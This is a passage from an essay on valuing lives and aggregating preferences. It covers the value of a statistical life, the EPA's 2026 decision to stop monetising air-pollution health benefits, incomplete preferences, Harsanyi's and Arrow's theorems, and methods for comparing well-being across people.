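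American agencies have found it hard to depart from a single figure. In 2003 an Environmental Protection Agency analysis used a lower value for people over 65, which provoked an outcry against the "senior discount". In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a value of $26 million for children, twice its figure for adults. It withdrew this guidance in a Federal Register notice (2026), objecting that the evidence came from only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. It added that the higher value could look like a way of inflating benefits to justify regulations the agency already wanted. These objections are reasons to distrust the $26 million figure, but they don't show that children and adults should count equally.

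### Income and welfare weights

The amount people would pay to avoid a risk depends on how much money they have. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 people, who all face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from polluted air. People in the richer town earn $100,000 and would each pay $2,000 to remove the risk, while people in the poorer town earn $20,000 and would each pay $400. The value of a statistical life is then $20 million in the richer town and $4 million in the poorer one. A $10 million filter that removes the whole risk would pass a cost-benefit test only in the richer town.

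US agencies avoid this result by using one figure for everybody. At $12 million, both towns get the filter. But if the poorer residents have to pay for it through higher electricity bills, each spends $1,000 on something worth $400 to them, so the uniform figure makes them worse off by their own preferences. If somebody else pays, they gain, though they might still have preferred the money. The official figure also still depends on income, because the Department of Transportation raises it as the country gets richer, so later deaths count for more than earlier ones.

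The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), proposes replacing sums of money with a weighted measure of well-being. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each person's income, health and other circumstances into a level of well-being, on a scale that is the same for everyone.
2. Transform these levels so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person is.
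3. Add up the results.

The conversion removes much of the bias towards the rich. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does five times as much good for someone who earns $20,000 as for someone who earns $100,000, so the $400 from a poorer resident counts as much as the $2,000 from a richer one. The second step, which applies the prioritarian view, makes the $400 count for more than the $2,000.

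Some economists answer that governments can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and benefits, and should judge safety rules by their total value in money. That is a good reason to leave out the weights if the government does redistribute the gains, but the officials who approve a filter rarely control the tax system. Adler's method also needs a common scale of well-being and a decision about how much priority to give the worse off, and people will disagree about both. An unweighted sum still involves a decision about priority, because it gives every dollar the same weight, whoever gains it. In 2023 the White House's budget office allowed agencies to use income weights, under which a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median. The Trump administration restored the older guidance, without these weights, in 2025.

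### Consent to a risk

A window cleaner who accepts $1,200 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has agreed to run the risk, but that doesn't mean the cleaner has agreed to die, or that the employer may do nothing when the rope starts to fray. Defenders of the figure can accept this. When a government sets a safety rule, nobody knows who will die, and everyone may prefer a small risk to the cost of removing it. Their choice would be like the one in Dougherty's example, where people with headaches each accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to be cured.

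This reply works only if the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. Suppose a factory saves $15 million by running without a filter, and its 10,000 neighbours would together pay $12 million to remove the risk. Running without the filter passes a standard cost-benefit test, because the factory could compensate the neighbours and still have $3 million left. But the test does not require the factory to pay them, and nobody has asked for their consent. Someone who agrees with Kant that people have dignity, not a price, can accept the cleaner's bargain and still object to the factory imposing this risk on its neighbours.

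Ana's case is different because the authority already knows who will die. It could tell her that it set its threshold years ago, when she and Ben had the same chance of needing either treatment, and that she would have supported the rule then. Harsanyi's impartial observer reasons in much the same way. But the authority could not make this argument to someone born with the illness, who never had an equal chance of benefiting from the rule.

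### The EPA's decision to stop valuing cleaner air

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a money value on the deaths its air pollution rules would prevent. In 2024 it estimated that a stricter limit on fine particle pollution would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the cost of compliance was $590 million. Dividing the net benefits by the deaths gives about $10 million per death, which is close to the value of a statistical life because avoided deaths make up most of the benefits.

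In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in its analysis of a new rule on gas turbines, many of them in power plants, and said its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA 2026). It will still estimate changes in emissions, and will return to money values when it has enough confidence in its models. It particularly criticises the use of one national average benefit per ton of pollution, because a ton does more harm near a city than far from one. It also considers the effects of pollution below the legal limits especially uncertain.

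The analysis still gives costs in dollars. The rule should save the operators of turbines built by 2032 a net $34 million to $87 million, counting fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life and discounting future savings at 3% a year. The annual estimates for nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone, add up to between a fall of 765 tons and a rise of 220 tons from 2027 to 2032. Because the savings are in dollars and the emissions are in tons, readers can't compare them directly to judge whether the savings justify the effect on health. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reports that the agency had valued the health benefits of a stricter 2024 proposal at up to $670 million.

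Hubbell and Krupnick object that an analysis that puts costs in dollars but leaves deaths out will favour rules that are too weak, because the deaths cannot be weighed against the costs. The missing value counts as zero in the dollar total. Uncertainty about a benefit does not justify counting it as zero. If the benefit is worth somewhere between $100 million and $500 million, even the lowest estimate is closer to the truth than zero. They add that costs are uncertain too, yet the EPA still publishes them. Hubbell led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. But Dudley, who thinks the old methods exaggerated the benefits, also argues that the agency should correct the estimates and report a range rather than leave them out.

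An EPA spokesperson told Axios that not monetising health effects is different from not considering them. That is true in principle, since officials can weigh asthma and early deaths without using a number. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, doubts that the change will alter any rule, because in recent years the agency has used such figures mostly to win public and political support. If he is right, the public loses more than officials do, because outsiders can use a published value, but not an official's private judgement, to check whether a rule is worth its cost.

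The decision gives little to people who think that life and money have no common measure, though it may look like a victory for them. They object to putting lives and money on one scale, and the EPA's analysis takes only the lives off it. A pluralist could ask the agency to present deaths and dollars side by side and explain its choice between them. That would require an estimate of the deaths, but the turbine analysis gives only tons of pollution.

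The policy extends beyond turbines to all proposals from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, according to an internal email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). The agency completed most of that repeal in September, and a fact sheet from EPA (2026) puts the savings at up to $310 billion. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the health benefits lost through the power plant repeal are worth more than twice the savings. It also estimated that the repeal, together with finished and planned changes to vehicle standards, will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

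## What remains of the sum when some options cannot be ranked

An agency that reports deaths and dollars without setting an exchange rate between them can still rank some of its options. A rule that prevents more deaths at a lower cost is better than its rival whatever a life is worth. Other pairs stay unranked until someone narrows the range of acceptable rates. Economists have worked out the same idea for preferences, so a utilitarian who drops the assumption that every pair of options can be ranked can still use numbers.

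### A set of utility functions

Suppose again that Ben would accept an operation that could cure or kill him if its chance of success were 90%, and refuse it if the chance were 70%. At chances in between, he prefers neither the operation nor his present life, but he is not indifferent between them.

We can describe Ben's preferences with two utility functions. Both assign 0 to death and 1 to full health, but one assigns 0.7 to his life in pain and the other assigns 0.9. He prefers one option to another when it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one.

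| Option | Pain counts as 0.7 | Pain counts as 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in pain | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Operation with an 80% chance of health | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Operation with an 85% chance of health | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Ben prefers the safer operation to the riskier one, but he ranks neither against staying in pain. This matches the small improvement argument, with a five-percentage-point higher chance of survival in place of the extra $10. Adding functions that give life in pain a value between 0.7 and 0.9 would not change Ben's rankings, because an option that scores at least as high as another at both 0.7 and 0.9 also does so at every value in between.

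Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this method works in general. Take any finite list of outcomes. A person's preferences among lotteries over them satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

the person likes p at least as much as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

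where E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p on the function u. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and we are back with von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Moving from one lottery to another shifts probability between outcomes, for example from pain to health and death. The proof relies on independence, which implies that whether Ben welcomes a shift does not depend on the rest of the lottery, and that if he welcomes two shifts he also welcomes their combination. When his preferences are complete, he welcomes each shift or its reverse, so the shifts he welcomes fill half of the space of possible shifts, and the flat edge of that half corresponds to one utility function. When his preferences have gaps, the shifts he welcomes fill only a wedge, and describing the wedge takes one utility function for each of its faces.

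In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann had looked instead for a single function that never contradicts the preferences a person does have. For Ben, any value strictly between 0.7 and 0.9 would do. An adviser who used 0.88 would leave him in pain and one who used 0.75 would recommend the safer operation, but neither would go against his preferences. But as Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function, because it doesn't show which options the person couldn't rank. Neither does a survey that forces people to pick one of two options, which is a common way to collect data for training AI systems.

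### Harsanyi's theorem with many sums

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop completeness for both individuals and society but keep the other lottery axioms and the Pareto principle. Subject to a technical condition, society's ranking is then represented by a set of weighted sums like Harsanyi's, instead of a single sum. Each sum has no negative weights and uses one utility function from each person's own set. One option is better overall than another when at least one sum ranks it higher and none ranks it lower.

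Harsanyi's original Pareto condition covers only indifference. Under this condition, each person can enter the sum twice, through one function with a positive weight and another with a negative weight.

The result for Ana depends on how much the authority leaves undecided. Suppose all the other patients are like Ben, so each cure adds between 0.1 and 0.3. The authority may also be unsure how much weight to give each patient's scale compared with Ana's. If it allows every combination of the figures it considers acceptable, the result depends on the number of cures as follows.

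| What the authority leaves open | Saving Ana is better | Neither is better | The cures are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each cure counts for 0.2 | 1 to 4 cures | 5 (equal) | 6 or more |
| The size of each gain, from 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 or more |
| Also each patient's weight, from half of Ana's to twice hers | 1 | 2 to 19 | 20 or more |
| Each patient's weight, without any limit | Never | Any number | Never |

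With no limit on the weights, only the Pareto principle remains. It favours neither programme, because Ana gains from one and the other patients gain from the other. Gaps in Ben's own preferences weaken the sum much less than a failure to compare him with Ana.

A dispute about fairness can widen the range of weights in the same way. Boot imagines 1,000 patients with one disease and enough money to treat half of them. Five hundred have a serious form and would each gain one QALY from treatment, while the others have a milder form and would each gain two. Suppose reasonable people weight a QALY for the sicker patients at one to three times a QALY for the others. Treating the sicker group then scores between 500 and 1,500, against 1,000 for the milder group, so neither comes first across the whole range. If patients in the milder group would each gain four QALYs, treating them would score 2,000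 and come first at every weight.

Danan and colleagues also show that society's ranking can be complete even if nobody's own ranking is. The authority could count every cure as 0.2. This satisfies the Pareto principle, because it applies only where people have preferences. But the authority would then rank the safer operation above Ben's life in pain, by 0.85 to 0.8, although Ben himself does not.

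Some economists think society should respect the judgements that people withhold as well as those they make. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds such a condition for cases where people give events a range of probabilities rather than exact ones. One person's tastes must then determine society's, even if everyone has the same range. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a related condition for lotteries and derives rules that can secure natural forms of unanimity that the rules of Danan and colleagues leave out.

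### Absolute priority and ordered lists

Someone who believes that no number of cures could outweigh Ana's life may still be able to rank every pair of options. Lexical priority is one way to express this belief. Under it, the smallest amount of one good outranks any amount of another. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to break ties. We can list each programme's lives saved first and its cures second. Then (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) ranks above (1, 4).

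Under risk, each entry in the list becomes an expected number, and no single utility function can replace the list. Suppose saving Ana is worth L and a cure is worth e, both positive. A chance p of saving her is worth pL, which is less than e whenever p is below e/L. If her life is worth a million cures, then one cure outweighs any chance of saving her below one in a million. Lexical priority requires any chance of saving her, however small, to outweigh the cure, so no finite L is large enough. Lexical priority therefore violates continuity, though it satisfies the other three lottery axioms. Planners can still add lists across people, entry by entry, and *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) treats aggregation without assuming either of the axioms in its title.

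Lexical priority forbids too much. Suppose an operation would certainly cure Ben's pain if he survived it, and the risk of death was one in a billion. The operation's list, which gives his chances of survival and of a cure, is (0.999999999, 0.999999999). The list for staying in pain is (1, 0), so he must refuse the operation. The same reasoning would forbid him any painkiller or car journey that raised his overall risk of death. An authority that followed the rule would pay for pain relief only when two budgets tied exactly in expected deaths, which almost never happens.

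Griffin distinguishes two kinds of priority. The stronger, "trumping", corresponds to lexical priority, so an extra minute of Ana's life would outrank any number of cures. The weaker, "discontinuity", takes two forms. In the first, "enough of A outranks any amount of B", so ten more years of life might outrank any number of cures, although ten more minutes would not. In the second, A takes priority only once there is enough of B, so an authority could fund a decent pain service before putting every further gain in life first.

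The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither kind of priority rules out measurement. Suppose saving Ana for ten years counts for 1 and n cures count for n/(n + 1). One cure counts for 0.5, nine for 0.9 and a million for slightly less than 1, so no number of cures matches her life. This score satisfies continuity, because a 40% chance of saving her counts for 0.4, which is less than one cure. A person can therefore rank a life above any number of cures when the results are certain and still accept small risks of death.

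The drawback is that the score is no longer a sum. The first cure adds 0.5 and the second adds about 0.17, although both patients gain equally. The score also violates the Pareto principle for lotteries, because it gives different values to the joint toss and the split toss in Harsanyi's proof. With two patients like Ben, a toss that cures both or neither scores 0.33, and a toss that cures one or the other scores 0.5. Someone who finds lexical priority too strict can adopt a score like this, but must explain why the authority should care which toss it uses when no patient does.

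### Losses through repeated choice

When neither of two options is better, an authority must still act. Sen argues that a choice is justified if no available alternative is better, even if the chosen option is not the best. Critics reply that a series of such choices can leave people worse off, as in Wu's example of coffee and tea.

Suppose each cure counts for between 0.1 and 0.3 of saving a life, and the authority has planned eight cures. Saving Ana is neither better nor worse than the eight cures, so it may switch to her. A month later, before her treatment starts, it gets the chance to pay for five cures instead. These are neither better nor worse than saving her, so it may switch again. Every step was permissible, yet three patients have lost their cures and nobody has gained anything. Someone who made similar switches between careers could end up in a worse music career than the one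 they started with, then pay a small fee to return to the original. They would be back where they began, with less money.

The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who keeps switching careers misunderstands what makes a career worth choosing. Success takes commitment, and a person who has chosen music may come to value it more. This is a good answer for careers but a less convincing one for the authority, since officials do not make Ana's life more valuable by choosing to save it.

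Broome's reply fits the authority's case better. When the authority chose Ana over eight cures, it in effect also chose her over five, because five are worse than eight. It should therefore refuse the later offer, unless it now rejects its earlier decision. Broome thinks someone who changes their mind this way may end up worse off without being irrational. The puzzling case is someone who endorses both decisions at once. Chang argues instead that when options are on a par, we can create a new reason to stick with one by committing to it.

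The authority can also avoid these losses, which come from settling the gaps in its preferences differently on different occasions, by picking one function from its set and using it for every decision. If it picked the function that counts each cure as 0.2, it would keep the eight cures, worth 1.6, and never make the first switch. It would then behave exactly like an authority with complete preferences, except that it could honestly tell Ana's family that a different figure would also have been acceptable.

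### Hare's lottery case

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare describes preferences that are insensitive to "mild sweetening", like those in the small improvement argument, and asks what they imply for risky choices. Suppose the authority cannot rank saving Ana against seven cures, and still could not if one option also cured one person's hay fever. It has two plans, and the toss of a fair coin will determine the result of each.

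| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | Save Ana and cure her hay fever | Cure seven patients, and the hay fever of one of them |
| Plain | Cure seven patients | Save Ana |

In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Wlodek Rabinowicz shows that two plausible principles conflict here:

- *State by state.* A plan is not better than another if its result is not better however the coin lands. On heads, the sweetened plan saves Ana without her hay fever and the plain plan cures seven patients, and neither result is better. The same is true on tails. The sweetened plan is therefore not better.
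- *Switching.* If heads and tails are equally likely, exchanging their results leaves a plan exactly as good as before. After this exchange, the plain plan saves Ana on heads and cures the seven on tails. The sweetened plan does the same and also cures someone's hay fever, so it is better.

Rabinowicz rejects the state-by-state principle. On his account, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if we may prefer either. A plan is better if every permissible ranking puts it first. Suppose the hay fever cure counts for 0.01. If each of the seven cures counts for 0.1, the sweetened plan has an expected value of 0.86 and the plain plan 0.85. If each counts for 0.3, the values are 1.56 and 1.55. The sweetened plan does worse on heads only if the seven cures outweigh Ana, and it does worse on tails only if she outweighs them. No ranking can make it do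 worse in both cases, which is why the state-by-state principle fails.

His own argument works without these numbers. Suppose a ranking puts Ana's sweetened result first, her plain result second, the sweetened cures third and the plain cures fourth. On heads, the sweetened plan gives the first result instead of the fourth, and on tails it gives the third instead of the second. The gain covers the whole ranking, so it is larger than the loss, which is only one step within it. The argument works only if the coin is close to fair. If it landed heads 51% of the time, the plain plan would score higher with each cure counted as 0.3, but the sweetened plan would still score higher at 0.1, so neither plan would be better.

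A critic might say that exchanging the results is not harmless, because an authority that chose the exchanged version of the plain plan could regret passing over a better result whichever way the coin fell. Rabinowicz answers by adding a fourth plan that improves on the original plain plan in the same way, so both versions give equal cause for regret.

However, some options may be incomparable in a stronger sense, so that we ought neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz gives the example of comparing the very painful death of one's mother with that of one's father. Making one death slightly less painful should not produce a preference. His solution does not work here because it relies on permissible rankings of the two options, and there are none. It seems that two plans must be incomparable if their results are incomparable however the coin lands, but switching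 also seems harmless. Rabinowicz calls this a paradox that he does not know how to resolve.

The independence axiom favours the sweetened plan even in this case, because replacing "save Ana" with its sweetened version improves the lottery, and so does replacing the seven cures with theirs. Defenders of the state-by-state principle must therefore reject independence or deny that the value of a plan depends only on the chances of its results. If they reject independence, they also lose the theorem that represents preferences with gaps by a set of functions. They can point out, however, that the authority, once it saw how the coin had landed, would not prefer what the sweetened plan had produced. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) takes the other side and refines Hare's rule for such choices, using all the coherent ways of filling in a person's missing preferences.

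A preference utilitarian has a further reason to choose the sweetened plan when the results concern different people. Under both plans, Ana has an even chance of survival and each of the seven has an even chance of a cure. The sweetened plan also gives Ana and one of the seven a chance of losing their hay fever. Both of them prefer it and nobody objects, so it is better by the Pareto principle. Hare's case is harder when all the results concern one person, because the choice then depends on whether someone with incomplete preferences must satisfy independence. An argument for independence that did not already assume complete preferences would settle that question.

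The dispute over Ana and the cures needs different evidence. If Ben's range of 0.7 to 0.9 shrinks towards a single figure as he learns more about the operation and has time to think, its width came mostly from ignorance, and better information would let the authority rank more of its options. If the range stays as wide after he knows everything relevant, four to nine cures will remain unranked against Ana's life, even if the authority gives every patient the same weight.

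## Whether one person's preferences can be weighed against another's

Giving every patient the same weight requires a common unit for their preferences, which the lottery method does not provide. Suppose Ana gains 10 from one policy and Ben gains 4 from another, each on their own scale. Ana's policy has the higher total, 10 to 4. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 5 leaves his preferences unchanged but raises his gain to 20, so his policy now has the higher total. Harsanyi's theorem does not solve this problem because it does not specify the weights.

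We can compare people's levels of well-being or the gaps between those levels. Greaves and Lederman give an example of each in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2017). Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and the gap between them was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. The utilitarian sum requires only comparisons of gaps. The authority has to know whether the rescue would do more for Ana than the cure would do for Ben, but not which of them would then have the better life.

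### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that science cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He was criticizing a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a rich man values a pound less than a poor man does, and moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied that the premise describes only how one person values successive pounds, so it doesn't establish how a rich man's valuation compares with a poor man's.

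Robbins argued that if two observers disagree about whether someone prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask that person or watch what they buy. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim to get more. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither person can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one. He thought we could call this claim hateful but could not prove it wrong.

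Robbins accepted that governments would go on comparing people's satisfaction. He thought it convenient to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he believed that modern societies based on any other assumption are unstable. He objected only to treating the assumption as a scientific finding, since he considered the comparison "essentially normative". In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

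Comparing well-being between people is a bigger problem for preference utilitarians than for hedonists, who can at least look for similar brain states behind similar pleasures. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng (1997) urges economists to study happiness instead of preference and to compare it between people. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that if all information about well-being came from people's preferences, we could not compare different people's well-being at all. He concludes that some of the information comes from elsewhere.

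In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), Greaves and Lederman also treat some comparisons as obviously true. Someone who gives $5 to a malaria charity loses far less than a child can expect to gain from a mosquito net. Robbins could accept this as a moral judgement, but a preference utilitarian needs to derive it from what the donor and the child prefer.

### Arrow's theorem

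The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 what happens if we rank policies without comparing people. He wanted a rule that meets four conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive social ranking, whatever preferences people have.
- If everyone prefers one policy to another, it ranks that policy higher.
- Its ranking of two policies depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
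- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and three policies, no rule meets all four. For Ana and Ben, the proof is short:

1. Suppose Ana prefers policy x to policy y, Ben prefers y to x, and the rule sides with Ana. By independence, it must do so whatever they think of a third policy, z.
2. Let Ana rank the policies x, y, z and let Ben rank them y, z, x. The rule puts x above y because it sides with Ana, and y above z because both of them prefer y. It must therefore put x above z, although Ben prefers z.
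3. The rule now sides with Ana on x and z as well. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends this to every pair, so Ana is a dictator. If the rule had sided with Ben at the start, he would be the dictator.
4. A tie between x and y does not help. Let Ana rank the policies z, x, y and let Ben rank them y, z, x. Both prefer z to x, and x ties with y, so z comes above y. The rule has again sided with Ana, and she becomes a dictator as before.

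The rule takes into account that Ana prefers x and Ben prefers y, but not that x would save her life while y would give him a toy. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which Pearce compares children's lives with toys and concludes that a choice between two options must depend on more than people's preferences between those two. The paper places the choice in a larger set of options, including some in which one child dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. If independence were weakened, a rule could take such options into account.

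### Which comparisons allow which rules

Sen concluded in 1970 that Arrow's rule fails because it uses too little information. He replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, as Nebel (2023) explains in *Ethics without numbers*. The rule must then produce the same result for any two sets of numbers that represent the same facts. For example, if Ben's preferences are meaningful but the size of his unit is not, the result must be the same whether his gain is 4 or 20.

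The rules that remain depend on what we can compare. Throughout the table, we assume independence and the Pareto principle. When comparisons between people are possible, we also assume that the rule treats everyone alike, and for comparisons of levels we add separability, as Harsanyi's third argument does.

| What we can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| The order of each person's own options | One person decides, and others only break ties |
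| The gaps within each person's life, but nothing between people | One person decides, and others only break ties |
| Different people's levels, but no gaps | Absolute priority for the worst-off person affected, or for the best-off |
| Different people's gaps, but not their levels | The utilitarian sum |

Arrow's result still holds if we measure the gaps within each life. Whenever Ana and Ben disagree about two policies, we can rescale Ben's preferences to make his gap between the policies larger or smaller than Ana's. A rule that must give the same answer on all these scales therefore cannot use the size of either gap.

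Nebel proposes defining social rules directly on how well off people are, instead of on numbers. A utility stands for a degree of well-being, just as "2 kilograms" stands for a mass. Sen himself noticed a problem with the numerical approach. If everyone's utility doubles, either everyone is better off or the unit has become smaller, and the numbers do not show which. Nebel argues that if everyone really is better off, a moral rule may respond to that.

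Rules can then add people's gains without comparing their well-being. We choose one gap in Ana's well-being and one in Ben's, express each person's gains as a fraction of their own gap, and add the fractions. Suppose the gap is 20 on Ana's scale and 5 on Ben's. Ana's gain of 10 then counts for 0.5, and Ben's gain of 4 counts for 0.8. If we multiply Ben's scale by 5, his gain becomes 20 and his gap becomes 25, so his gain still counts for 0.8.

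This avoids Arrow's result, but someone still has to choose the gaps. If Ben's gap were 10 instead of 5, his gain would count for 0.4 and Ana would win. Nebel admits that theories without such special gaps are simpler, but suggests that the right choice may be a moral fact, perhaps one we cannot know. This suggestion does not help a preference utilitarian, because Ana's and Ben's preferences do not determine the gaps.

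Nebel also questions the step from comparing gaps to summing them. Without numbers, the argument needs the premise that it never matters who gets which gain, even when we cannot say who is better off. Together with the Pareto principle, this premise already implies summing, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts utilitarianism.

### The same range for everyone

The simplest way to put everyone's preferences on a common scale is to give each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these numbers, and Dhillon and Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that this scaling prevents people from gaining influence by reporting enormous utilities. It also seems fair, since everyone's scale has the same length.

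The difficulty is deciding which options to include. Suppose there are four patients like Ben, and the authority lists everything it could do.

| Option | Ana | Each of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| Save Ana | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cure the four patients | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
| Save Ana but let the four patients die | 1 | 0 |

Everyone's scale already runs from 0 to 1. Saving Ana counts for 1 and the four cures count for 0.8 in total, so the authority should save her. But nobody would choose the last option, saving Ana and letting the others die, because saving her without letting them die is just as good for her and better for them. If the authority removes that option, the worst option for each of the four becomes life in pain, which now gets 0. Each cure then counts for 1, and the four cures outweigh Ana's life by 4 to 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out that Arrow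 had already noticed this sensitivity to clearly inferior options.

If we instead fixed the range using the best and worst lives each person could lead, someone's claim to treatment could depend on fears that have nothing to do with her illness. Suppose Ana regards some form of torture as far below death as health is above it. Her range is then twice the distance from death to health, so saving her life counts for 0.5 instead of 1, and she loses half her claim to treatment because she dreads torture.

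### The same spread for everyone

Variance normalisation measures each of a person's gains in standard deviations of that person's utilities. It therefore uses all of the person's options, whereas a range depends only on the best and worst. Greaves and Lederman cite a 2014 manuscript on this method by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

For the four options in the table, the standard deviation is 0.5 for Ana and about 0.38 for each patient. Saving Ana is therefore worth 1/0.5 = 2, and each cure is worth 0.2/0.384, or about 0.52. The four cures are worth 2.08 together, so the authority should pay for them. Giving everyone the same spread instead of the same range changes the choice from saving Ana to curing the patients, even though the preferences and options are the same.

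Equalising the spread also creates a problem, because the result depends on how finely we describe the options. Suppose the authority could let the four patients die in two ways, by closing their ward or by withdrawing their drugs, and lists these separately. This changes nothing for anyone, but the patients' standard deviation rises to 0.43 and Ana's falls slightly to 0.49. Saving Ana is now worth 2.04 and curing the four patients is worth 1.86, so the authority should save Ana after all. Equalising the range avoids this problem, because listing an option twice does not change the range.

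Other rules avoid the choice of unit but require a different choice. The Nash rule, for example, requires a baseline, because it ranks programmes by multiplying together people's gains over that baseline. Multiplying Ben's scale by 5 multiplies every product by 5, so the ranking doesn't change. But if the baseline is death, every programme in which Ana dies scores zero, so no number of cures could outweigh her life.

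Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule are all sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the common unit. They call people's utilities comparable if some change, definable without reference to anyone's preferences, raises each person's utility by one unit. For example, if each extra loaf of bread raises everyone's utility by 1, the loaf is a common unit, though units can be much more abstract. For groups with sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, every sum of comparable utilities is one of these three rules or a simple combination of them.

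This narrows the options considerably and partly answers the complaint that Harsanyi had no good reason to use lottery utilities, but it does not determine which of the three to use. Caradonna and Raines say that when several units fit people's preferences, a planner needs further economic or normative reasons to pick one.

### Imagining another person's preferences

R. M. Hare tried to derive the common scale from imagining oneself in other people's positions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who fully knows what another person's suffering is like for them will want, just as strongly, not to suffer like that in that person's position. An official who fully imagines being Ben would therefore want relief in Ben's position as strongly as Ben does. After doing the same for Ana, the official would have both preferences and could weigh them as they would any other conflicting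 preferences of their own.

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik similarly argued that another person can experience Ben's situation only by becoming Ben in imagination. Greaves and Lederman reply that understanding a preference does not require sharing it. Two people may imagine exactly the same life and react to it differently.

Hare could answer that an official who does not feel Ben's desire at full strength has not fully imagined it. But this assumes there is already a fact about how strong Ben's desire is compared with the official's, which is what we wanted to explain. Careful imagination may be good evidence about such a fact, as when a parent judges which of two children is more upset, but it cannot create the fact. If two officials imagine Ben and Ana equally carefully and disagree, Robbins's question about how to test their judgments remains.

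### Preferences over being one person or another

Harsanyi and Arrow tried to compare different people's preferences using what philosophers call extended preferences. These are preferences for being one person rather than another, such as being Ana, with her tastes and circumstances, rather than Ben, with his. If someone also has extended preferences between lotteries over such lives, the lottery method gives that person a single scale covering both Ana's life and Ben's.

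Greaves and Lederman think Ben can have a preference about being Ana even though he could not possibly be her, and that the worry that this is absurd rests on a confusion. They explain the confusion with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar through a supermarket before realising that he was the one spilling it. He had known that someone was making a mess, but not that he was. If beliefs can be about oneself in this way, so can preferences, and people can prefer things they know to be false, such as being well when they are ill.

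The harder question is whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi and Arrow held that everyone's are fundamentally the same. Harsanyi argued that differences in taste have causes, such as upbringing and genes, and that people would rank lives the same way if the lives they compared included these causes. Broome replies that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about.

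Greaves and Lederman develop his example of Olga, who values learning above money, and Neil, who does the reverse. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves banking. Her preference need not change when the comparison includes the upbringing that produced the banker's tastes, because her own upbringing still shapes what she wants.

If people's extended preferences differ, the theory needs a rule for combining them, and Greaves and Lederman show in their 2017 paper that this leads to a problem like Arrow's. They recommend rules that violate independence, but they think the theory faces three unattractive choices even if such a rule can be found.

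People can disagree about what is good for someone else. Olga might think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather see them frustrated. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer policy w to policy z for their own lives, but everyone, including them, would rather be Ana under z than Ben under w, and Ben under z than Ana under w. If we respect both people's preferences about their own lives and everyone's unanimous preferences, we get a circle in which Ana under w is better off than Ana under z, who is better off than Ben under w, who is better off than Ben under z, who is better off than Ana under w.

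*It can require that nobody rationally prefers a worse life to a better one.* This rules out the circle. But if two rational people disagree about which of two lives is better, neither life can be better. In a large population, someone will almost always disagree. If even one rational person considered education a curse, an educated life could not be better than an otherwise identical life without education.

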